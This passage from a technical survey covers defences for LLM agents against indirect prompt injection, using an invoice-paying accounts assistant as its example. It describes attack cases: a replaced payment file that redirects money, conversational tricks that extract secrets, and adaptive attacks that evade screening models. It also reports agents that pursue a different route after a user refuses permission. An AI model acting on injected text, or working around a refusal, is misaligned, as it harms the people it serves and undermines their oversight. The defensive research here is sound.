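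*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) instead uses a language model to extract the needed values and apply constraints, such as an age between 0 and 120 or a city that really exists. Combined with a check for text that triggers tool calls, this method kept the average attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo. But it was tested against only three standard attacks, and an attacker who knew the method could try to mislead the parsing model.

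Writing the format also takes work. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for bug reports. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model derive theirs from harmless conversations, which saves labour, but a person still needs to review the result because anything the specification permits will pass. An "unclear" option that sends the message to a person is worth including, because without one the reader has to put an unusual email into a category that doesn't fit.

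If the company could not accept the result of the worst message the format allows, the format needs a narrower range, a check against records or a person's approval.

### Tasks that need free text

Some tasks have no suitable format because nobody can list in advance what will matter in the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a search engine built on a language model, which has to read whatever websites contain. Yu and colleagues found the same difficulty with summarising an email, since the email may include the injected instruction. If the summary is for a person, it can still go directly to that person as a variable. The problem is harder when the acting layer itself needs the meaning, for example to repair a program from a user's description or to follow an unfamiliar written procedure.

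The instruction "Do what Marsh asks in her last email" falls somewhere between. The company could list the requests it will handle automatically, such as resending a receipt or confirming a payment date, and the mail layer would choose from that list. Anything else would go to the clerk.

For tasks that cannot fit a list, Hu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind type-directed separation, allow very short free text. Their reading agent sees the untrusted material and the acting agent's progress, then sends a hint about the next step. In the main bug-fixing test, hints were limited to 100 characters, and a language model screened them for injected instructions. With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent and none for a version whose reader could send nothing. The agent avoided the large loss that Jacob and colleagues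 measured with the same model, although the two tests used different selections of bugs.

The protection is weaker because a hundred characters can carry about 657 bits, some eighteen times as much as the invoice record. The design relies on so short a text rarely being able to both evade the screening model and persuade the acting one. Ordinary attacks on the bug-fixing agent never succeeded, but attacks designed with knowledge of the system succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each without another success, which suggests that chance played a large part. However, an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying until one succeeds.

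Raising the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. At the shorter limits, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected one. Short hints may be reasonable for a coding agent if a person reviews every change before it takes effect, but they are a poor choice for instructions to a payment layer, where a single successful attack can move money and a fixed format is available.

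## Labelling data and checking it before each action

A fixed format limits what an email can put into an invoice record, but the record doesn't show whether a stranger or a colleague supplied the amount. Information-flow control preserves that history by attaching a label to each piece of data. Software works out the label of anything derived from that data, and a check at each sink compares the label with a written rule. The check does not depend on the wording of the text, so a more persuasive injection is no more likely to pass.

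### How labels combine

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds labels from two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A label is the set of marks that apply, so there are four labels: ∅ (trusted and public), {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Data may flow from one label to another if the second has every mark the first has. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so {U} ⊑ {U, S} is true and {U} ⊑ {S} is false.

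When a program combines several values, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the lowest label that all of them may flow to. The symbol for the join is ⊔:

ℓ(result) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

When labels are sets of marks, their join is the union, so {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. Adding an untrusted delivery charge to a trusted price gives an untrusted total.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes finer labels. A secrecy label can list the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those who appear on every list. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the join merges the lists.

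Because anything in a model's context may influence its answer, the conversation has a label of its own, which rises with each new message:

new conversation label = old conversation label ⊔ ℓ(message)

Everything the model writes gets the conversation's label, including each argument of a tool call. The call itself also has a label, because a stranger might cause a payment without supplying any of its details. Before the call runs, the software checks that the call's label and each argument's label may flow to the highest label the policy accepts for that call or argument.

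Costa and colleagues suggest two basic policies. Every part of an action with consequences must be labelled trusted, and information may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an injection can leak, but does not by itself prevent the injection.

### One payment, blocked and then allowed

Suppose that S marks any data the company keeps secret from its suppliers, such as its bank balance. Marsh Printing's account number and orders don't have this mark, since Marsh already has them. The payment tool could have the following policy.

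| Part of the payment call | Highest label accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | {S} | A stranger must not cause a payment, though a company secret may |
| Account number | {S} | A stranger must not choose where the money goes |
| Amount | ∅ | A stranger must not set it, and the supplier will see it |
| Reference | {U} | The supplier will read it, so it must not contain secrets |

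The clerk asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from Marsh Printing, and one model does all the work in a single conversation.

| Step | Label of the new data | Conversation label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk's request arrives | ∅ | ∅ |
| 2. The model looks up Marsh's account number | ∅ | ∅ |
| 3. The model reads Marsh's latest email | {U} | {U} |
| 4. The model writes a payment call for £940 | {U} on the call and every argument | {U} |
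| 5. The software checks the decision to pay | {U} ⊑ {S} is false | Payment blocked |

The invoice was genuine and the account number came from the supplier file. But the model wrote the number into the call after reading the email, and the software cannot distinguish an accurate copy from one that the email has altered. Only the reference would have passed the check. If the model had also read the bank balance, the conversation's label would have been {U, S} and the reference would have failed too.

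The clerk now makes a more specific request, to pay Marsh Printing for order 77 and quote the invoice number from the company's latest email. This time the software keeps untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, and each variable has its own label.

| Step | Label of the new data | Planner's conversation label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk's request arrives | ∅ | ∅ |
| 2. The software fetches the email and stores it as VAR1 | {U} | ∅ |
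| 3. A quarantined model extracts the invoice number, which becomes VAR2 | {U} | ∅ |
| 4. The planner looks up Marsh's account number and the amount of order 77 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 5. The planner writes a payment call with VAR2 as the reference | {U} on the reference, ∅ on the rest | ∅ |
| 6. The software checks all four parts | ∅ ⊑ {S}, ∅ ⊑ {S}, ∅ ⊑ ∅ and {U} ⊑ {U} are true | Payment allowed |

The email still supplies some of the payment details, but only those the policy allows to come from a stranger. Even if the email bills the company for £9,400, the amount paid comes from the order.

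This works because the clerk named the order. If the clerk had asked for "the latest invoice" again, the software would have had to take the order number from the email. The order number would then be labelled {U}, and so would the amount, because a record gets the label of whatever the software used to look it up. The check would block the payment even though the amount came from the company's own files.

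### Label creep

In the blocked run, a single email prevented every later payment in the same conversation, even payments unrelated to it. This problem, known as label creep, occurs because a conversation's label can only rise. An assistant that works for long enough can therefore no longer do anything important.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. They compared an ordinary agent with FIDES, a system they built to reduce label creep. The figures are the shares of tasks completed.

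| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With label checks on, the ordinary agent could no longer do more than 60% of the banking tasks it could do without them. The checks did not reduce its performance on travel tasks, because many travel tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no secret data is sent out.

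One remedy is to read untrusted text in a separate conversation. LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, has two commands for this. "Fork" runs a step on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and "clear" empties a conversation. To quarantine an email, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to ask the model about the email, and keeps only the answer. The answer is still labelled {U}, but the main conversation keeps the label ∅ unless the program adds the answer to it.

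When a model's code fails, an agent usually shows the model the error message and asks it to try again. If the code had already handled an email, the message may contain some of the email's text, which would taint the conversation again. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, therefore tests its code on invented data first. During these tests, tools that would change something do nothing, and the tool for reading files always returns the same placeholder.

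The remedy in the allowed run is to hold values by reference. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the way CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted data from tainting the planner's context. FIDES decides field by field, hiding a value only if showing it would raise the conversation's label. For example, the planner could see an email's authenticated sender while the subject and body stay hidden.

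If the planner needs information about a hidden value, FIDES can give it a quarantined model's answer in a restricted type, much as in type-directed separation. The label includes this type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text.

GPT-4o was not very good at handling variables, which explains much of the drop in travel tasks. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Averaged over the four kinds of task, with label checks on for both agents, FIDES did better than the ordinary agent by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The model itself caused some of the remaining creep. In one Slack task, the planner listed all the channels even though the user had named the channel, and that unnecessary call tainted the conversation.

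For finer tracking of labels, Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others, which searches for a smaller part of the context that is enough to produce a comparable answer. The model then answers again from that part alone, and the new answer gets only that part's label.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that separately tracks what influenced each field of a tool call. A file path found in an error log may fill the path field once trusted code has validated it, but that permission applies to no other field, so the log cannot determine which tool is called or mark a change as approved. If the log influences the model's choice of tool, the system treats that choice as untrusted, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. In 400 test runs of a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions, and 231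 runs ended in a safe completion. Someone has to classify every field of every tool, because the system rejects any call that contains an unclassified field.

### Noninterference when outputs are random

Labels protect a system only if everything that affects an output also affects that output's label. The corresponding property of the whole system is noninterference, which means that changing protected inputs does not change the outputs they must not influence. A language model samples its answers at random, so two runs on the same input may differ, and the definition has to compare the probabilities of outputs.

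Choose a label n, and call data visible if its label may flow to n. Write x ~ₙ x′ for two inputs that differ only in data that is not visible, and Pₙ(o | x) for the probability that a run on x ends in the visible outcome o. Noninterference requires, for every n and every o:

x ~ₙ x′ ⟹ Pₙ(o | x) = Pₙ(o | x′)

For integrity, let n = {S}, which makes everything visible except untrusted data. The two inputs could then contain the same request and company records but different emails. If the assistant makes a certain trusted payment in 90% of runs with one email, it must make that payment in 90% of runs with the other. For secrecy, let n = {U}. The same formula then requires that the bank balance not affect anything a supplier can see.

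Garby and colleagues proved a weaker version, which they call termination-insensitive. Some runs never reach an outcome, because the program loops forever or because a label check stops it, and the probabilities of the outcomes then add up to less than 1. The weaker version requires only that some third set of probabilities, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both of the others for every outcome. This is the same as requiring that

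Σₒ max(Pₙ(o | x), Pₙ(o | x′)) ≤ 1

Suppose the assistant pays £940 in 90% of runs with a genuine email and stops in the other 10%. With a hostile email, it pays £940 in 60% of runs and stops in 40%. The sum is 0.9, so the condition holds, although the hostile email prevents many payments. If the assistant instead paid £940 in 60% of runs with the hostile email and £9,400 in 30%, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the condition would fail.

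The guarantee weakens as more runs stop. Garby and colleagues showed that the statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes (half the sum of the differences in probability) is at most the average of the two stopping rates. In the prevented-payments example, the limit is 25% and the actual distance is 15%. If every run finishes, the distance must be zero, so the weaker version becomes the original one.

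The termination-insensitive version therefore does not cover whether a run finishes. A stranger may be able to prevent a payment, and anyone who notices that a run has stopped may learn something about a secret. A single run leaks at most one bit this way, but an agent that keeps retrying can leak another each time. The formula also compares only outcomes, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from how long a run takes.

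### What the LLMbda proofs cover

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical language of functions. An LLMbda program can query a model, run code that the model writes, attach labels and test them. It also keeps a label for the branch it is in, so that a step taken because of a secret counts as secret. Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter for these programs and proved theorems about it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

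The main theorem about LLMbda is that every program without endorsement satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. This holds even for agents that write their own code, no matter what code a hijacked model produces.

The proof compares each program with an altered version that skips a step and returns an empty value as soon as the step's label is no longer visible at n. The altered version never uses hidden data, so its outcome probabilities are the same for x and x′. It also reaches each visible outcome at least as often as the original, because it cannot get stuck in a step it skips. Its probabilities are therefore the third set the definition requires.

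A separate theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot cause a secret to leak, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted input, but it does not guarantee integrity. Garby and colleagues also proved that the interpreter produces each result with the probability that the mathematical definition assigns to it.

These theorems rest on several assumptions about the world outside the proof:

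- The model's answer depends only on the conversation it receives, with fixed probabilities. A commercial service that carried memories from one conversation to another would break this assumption.
- The developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check at every sensitive sink.
- All data and tools are part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a real bank or mail server changes independently of the program.
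- The code that contacts the model over the network, which the proof treats as a black box, does its job.

None of the assumptions requires the model to be honest. If the planner is not allowed to endorse anything, even a fully compromised planner can only write code that has to pass the tools' label checks. But the checks only cover where data came from, so they would not stop a misaligned planner from paying a disputed invoice.

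### Randori on the banking tasks

Randori's planner writes code for the task, practises on the invented data, writes a final version and only then runs it on the real data. The code may include endorsements. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each combined with nine attacks. They ran every combination three times with each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, though not all of those runs finished.

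| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% / 64.6% | 2 of 432 / 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported / 54.2% | Not reported / 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% / 70.8% | 1 of 240 / 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% / 37.5% | 0 of 231 / 0 of 357 |

With the third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the tasks and resisted every attack.

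Both successful attacks used the same combination of task and injection. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner wrote code to endorse the payment details in the file before it had seen them. The recipient's label was therefore trusted when the payment tool checked it, and the payment went through. The proof still holds, because its integrity guarantee covers only programs without endorsement. Garby and colleagues report that the label check blocks the attack if the planner is not allowed to endorse, but the agent then cannot use a genuine payment file either.

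One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same kind of case. The user had left the decision to whoever wrote the file, and a record of where the data came from cannot show whether that was wise.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because it checks less. It implements only some of CaMeL's policies and is less strict about them. Its tool for immediate payments, for example, requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so Marsh Printing could still collect £9,400 for a £940 job. The comparison also covers only 16 tasks, so the margins of error on the completion rates are around 20 percentage points either way.

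The attack figures are also of little use for judging labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the agent's plan would never have used, so planning before reading was generally enough to defeat it. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished, which leaves very little for label checks to improve on. The benchmark also uses only nine fixed attacks, so it doesn't test the agent against an attacker who has studied it.

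### What FIDES and CaMeL leave open

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It rules out direct flows of secret data but ignores what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the planner checks the bank balance and then sends Marsh a standard message saying that payment will be late. The message comes from a public template, so its label allows the planner to send it, but sending it reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

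Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against FIDES with its checks on, 21 with its checks off, and 152 against the ordinary agent without checks. AgentDojo's scoring had recorded three successes against the checked version, but they rejected these after examining them by hand.

Their labelling method makes the zero less impressive. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real designer has no list of the attacks to expect. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one transaction's amount was high. The amount counted as trusted because no attack in the benchmark had used that field, but anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount. It is safer to label each field according to who could have written it, as in the earlier table of the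 accounts assistant's tools.

CaMeL's planner writes a program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking each value's sources and permitted readers. This is more flexible than a fixed agent loop, but Garby and colleagues found places where the tracking fails. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch the program takes, so a variable left unchanged can reveal a secret without being marked as secret. An untrusted value becomes trusted when the program inserts it into a longer text. And CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on errors from the previous one.

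These criticisms come from the designers of a competing system, but they are specific enough to check against CaMeL's code. CaMeL's developers call a formal treatment a crucial next step. The policy checks also matter, despite the small numbers in the table. With the checks off, one planner that was asked to follow a file's instructions wrote a loop that turned the file's contents into tool calls. This gave the attacker the control over tool calls that the dual-model pattern was meant to withhold.

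### FLOWSEAL and PACE

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who uses ordinary conversation to get private information out of an agent. For example, a supplier might share a planning document with the accounts assistant and ask it to fill in the company's part, including how much cash is available. Shim and colleagues tested an elaborate prompt that told the model to verify identity and consent before answering any request for information. Attackers got around it by presenting the request as joint work, by drawing conclusions from what the agent refused to do, or by splitting the request and the answer between channels. They obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items, because the model often failed to recognise that it was being asked for information.

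FLOWSEAL, a system by Shim and colleagues, labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from. An interceptor outside the model checks every call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model has noticed a risk. Shim and colleagues prove a "no write down" property like Bell and LaPadula's, with exceptions for controlled release.

The weak point is deciding what counts as a release, because a message can disclose a record in completely different words. FLOWSEAL therefore uses a language model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. That model is not given the attacker's conversation, but its comparison may still be wrong. In tests, FLOWSEAL reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope, so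 an agent that reads strangers' emails also needs a defence against it.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines flow tracking with a check on what each tool call would do. It keeps a graph of the data that went into each call. Just before a call runs, PACE freezes the arguments and looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes the least disruptive way to cut the path, such as blocking the call. It also compares the call's concrete effects with the authority granted by the user's authenticated request. Model-generated text cannot extend that authority.

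Li and colleagues also explain why vetting a tool before installation may not replace this check. Two mail tools can have identical code but different written instructions. One tells the model to fill in a template, and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code could not tell the tools apart. The difference becomes visible when the agent is about to send a particular message.

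PACE's guarantees apply only to flows that its graph represents. PACE searches for re-encoded copies of secrets, but it can miss a secret that a model has paraphrased, translated or split up. The guarantees also do not cover the configuration used in the experiments, which may restore a call that the path check has blocked, or repair a call without checking it again.

That version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, and its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to the check on effects, which suggests that tracking paths added relatively little in these tests. An attacker who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 attempts, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

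| System | What it tracks | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Trust and secrecy of every value, conversation and branch | Termination-insensitive noninterference without endorsement; secrecy even with it | Integrity of anything the planner endorses |
| FIDES | Trust and secrecy of each field, and the type of each answer | No direct flow of secrets to forbidden readers | Secrets that the choice of actions reveals |
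| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers of each value in the planner's program | Nothing formally proven | About half of the banking tasks, with checks on |
| FLOWSEAL | The owner of each sensitive record | No write-down, apart from controlled release | Protection against injection; certainty about what a message discloses |
| PACE | Declared flows between data and tool calls, and the effects of each call | No represented path to an unsafe effect, and only authorised effects | Flows outside the graph; the guarantee itself in the tested version |

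Strict label checks would cause little trouble in the accounts assistant when a clerk names an order. But clerks will mostly ask it to pay whatever has arrived by email, and a strict check blocks those requests whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

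## Allowing exceptions

Suppose an employee tells an office agent, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The email determines whether the agent adds an entry and supplies the date and title. The tool call and its arguments therefore have the label {U}, and a policy that stops untrusted text from causing actions blocks the call. Noninterference would require the calendar to be the same whatever the email contained, but the employee wants the calendar to depend on the email.

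This conflict remains even with a fixed message format or better planning. If the mail layer could send only a yes-or-no answer and a date, injected instructions would be kept out, but a stranger would still determine the answer. As for planning, three of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it says, and Garby and colleagues report that an agent cannot do them if it may never treat the file's contents as trusted. When they stopped Randori from making exceptions, its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. They also cite TypeGuard, another system that enforces flow rules, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

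### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, as when a PFI user approves outside instructions. If the employee endorses the date in a meeting request, the agent may enter it in the calendar. Endorsement changes only the label and doesn't correct the data, so an amount may still be false after a clerk endorses it. Declassification deliberately allows the release of secret data. If the company declassifies the date of its next payment run, the accounts assistant may tell a supplier when to expect the money, even though that date depends partly on the secret bank balance.

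Whoever grants an exception must not be influenced by the data concerned. In the integrity scheme that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, data can move up a level only through endorsement from a trusted channel. A model that has read an email cannot endorse it, because the email's content may have caused the endorsement. The authority of the person granting an exception should also match the possible damage. A clerk might endorse an invoice amount, but a change of bank details should need endorsement from someone who has phoned the supplier. Only the owner of a secret, or someone acting for the owner, should declassify it.

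An exception should cover as little data as possible. Endorsing only the amount of invoice 318, £940, is safer than endorsing the whole email, which would also cover the account number and any instruction in the text.

An exception should also expire quickly. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an action, such as opening a network connection, would break the sandbox's rules, and considers "allow-once / run-many" inadequate. The agent may have read a hostile page since the user last approved an action, so an old approval is weak evidence that the next request is safe.

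For some actions, NVIDIA allows no exceptions. An agent may not change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them by hand. Companies can also ban access to certain files in a way that individual users cannot override.

Each exception needs a record of who granted it, the exact value, its source, its old and new labels, and the action that used it. If the company later discovers that an email was forged, it can find every payment that relied on that email. The agent must not be able to edit this record.

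Declassification is harder to grant in advance. Telling a supplier that its payment will be late may be harmless, but telling the company's lender may be damaging. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes an agent that can ask for endorsement but, by design, not for declassification. Its designers reasoned that a person can judge a particular message better than a general permission to release a piece of data.

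### How LLMbda confines an endorsement

LLMbda, the programming language for agents, has an explicit command called "endorse", so a reviewer can search a program for every exception it contains. The command treats a label as a pair, with one part for integrity and one for secrecy. It takes a target label t and a value with label v, and gives the value a new label:

new label = b ⊔ (integrity part of t, secrecy part of v)

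Here b is the label of the branch the program is in. The secrecy part always comes from the value itself, so the choice of target cannot lower it. The table shows what happens when the target is ∅, which is trusted and public.

| Value's label | Branch's label | Label after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| {U} | ∅ | ∅ |
| {U, S} | ∅ | {S} |
| {U} | {U} | {U} |

Suppose the assistant divides the amount in a supplier's email by the bank balance to see how much of the company's cash the invoice would use. The result has the label {U, S}. Endorsing it removes U, so under the payment policy set out earlier it may influence the decision to pay. S remains, so the result still cannot appear in the payment reference, which the supplier can read. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement never causes a secret to leak, and the same construction with the two parts swapped would give a declassify command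 that leaves integrity unchanged.

The rule in the last row of the table stops an injection from granting its own exceptions. If a model writes code after reading a hostile email, that code runs in an untrusted branch, where endorsing a value has no effect. The protection fails if the program has already endorsed the hostile text, because code based on that text then runs as trusted and can endorse other values.

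Garby and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter command that adds a further mark to everything it endorses and rejects any value that already has the mark, so that one exception can't be the basis for another. They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list of n items, which limits a stranger's influence to at most log₂ n bits per use. They have not formally characterised what either version guarantees.

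The fixed list works for an email's category but not for an account number or an amount, so it would have blocked genuine payment files as well as the two successful attacks on Randori. The extra mark would not have stopped those attacks, because nobody had previously endorsed the false payment details.

Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies such an endorsement, since someone who says "pay the bill in this file" has chosen to rely on the file. But Randori's planner decides which endorsements the request implies. It decides before reading the file, so the file's contents can't add endorsements, but the language doesn't stop the planner from endorsing more than the request justifies. A company that doesn't fully trust its planner should reserve the command for its staff and for rules they have written.

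### What a person needs to see

When a clerk approves a payment that the label check has blocked, the approval works as an endorsement. It is only as reliable as the clerk's judgement, which depends on the information in the request.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

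A useful payment request would state the amount, the recipient, where each value came from and what the company's own records say. It might read: "Pay £1,990 to Marsh Printing. The amount comes from an email received today. Order 77 says £940." *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. Ordinary software should write the request from the tool call's final arguments. If the model that read the email explains why the payment is necessary, the attacker may influence the clerk as well as the model.

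A refusal also needs a clear meaning, because agents tend to look for another route when a user denies permission. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the clerk refuses to pay £1,990 for an invoice, the software should also reject two payments of £995 for it.

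### Why frequent requests become a habit

People who have to approve every step gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they consider a proposal as a whole.

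Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would do them no harm. People may be more careful with their own files or their employer's money. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that repetition matters, and users' behaviour outside the experiment suggests the same. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.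 In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may equally reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore create a permanent rule from requests that a user approved only because they were tired.

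An obvious remedy is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model to review actions, and a third set standing rules. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

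The group with standing rules saw fewer requests than the group that had to approve each action, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but its blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

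Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse, but it does show that fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. If a rule requires the agent to ask, the person still has to judge the action when the request arrives.

### Prudentia and the measurement of autonomy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* treats the need for human approval as a cost that designers should measure. It describes autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval while remaining secure. In practice, it uses two related measures. Let v(τᵢ) be the number of tool calls in the agent's run on task i that break the flow policy and therefore need a person. Then

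approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks completed

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no human help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

The distinction exposes a bias in earlier comparisons, which set the TCR@0 of a protected agent against the TCR@∞ of an ordinary one. This exaggerated how much protection reduces task completion. Many products require approval for every consequential action, so an ordinary agent in such a product would also stop if nobody was there to approve.

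Prudentia, the agent introduced in the paper, adds planning to FIDES. FIDES checks labels, but its planner doesn't know the rules and may break them unnecessarily. Prudentia's planner sees the policy for each tool and the current label of its own conversation. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It then chooses between two ways of opening the variable:

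- If consequential actions will follow, it can ask the user to endorse the data, which keeps the conversation trusted.
- If none will follow, it can open the data without asking and accept that the conversation becomes untrusted.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent only had to report what it found, so it opened the data without asking anyone. The measure counts this as full autonomy, although the agent gave the user a link from an untrusted email.

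Asking for endorsement saves more approvals when an email lists several tasks. If it lists ten actions, an agent that reads it without endorsement needs ten approvals, but a single endorsement covers them all. If an attacker added an eleventh action, it would also run without further approval. Endorsing a long email may need more care than approving ten specific actions, but it adds less to the approval load.

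The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo, averaging five runs. The table gives the results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed without approval (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent, approval only where label checks fail | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
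| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Label checks alone reduced the approval load by about a fifth without affecting the tasks completed. Prudentia reduced it by 86% compared with the ordinary agent. The benefit depends on the model, apparently because planning around a policy requires a fairly capable one. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approval and had an approval load of 7.8, compared with 42.5% and 23.8 for Prudentia.

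The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated GitLab and Reddit websites while attackers plant text in posts and issues. Across four models, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what strangers have written. The results therefore don't show how Prudentia would handle tasks in which the agent must act on untrusted text.

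No real person approved anything in either test. The researchers assumed that users would approve the calls needed to complete a task and stop any harmful ones, but the experiment with paid testers casts doubt on this. They acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests, and they leave the design of those requests for later work. They also note that a label check cannot replace human review for every purpose, because it does not detect when a model has misunderstood the task.

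### Forty invoices in one day

Suppose the accounts assistant receives 40 invoices by email in one day, and a clerk asks it to pay whatever is due. The emails influence every decision to pay, so a strict policy requires the clerk to approve all 40 payments.

The finance manager then writes a standing endorsement that allows an invoice to cause a payment if the supplier is on file, the invoice matches an open order in number and amount, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, and nobody disputes the invoice. As in the earlier designs, the email only selects an order, and the account number and amount come from the company's records.

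| Kind of invoice | Number | Strict policy | With trusted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition | 27 | Clerk decides | Software pays |
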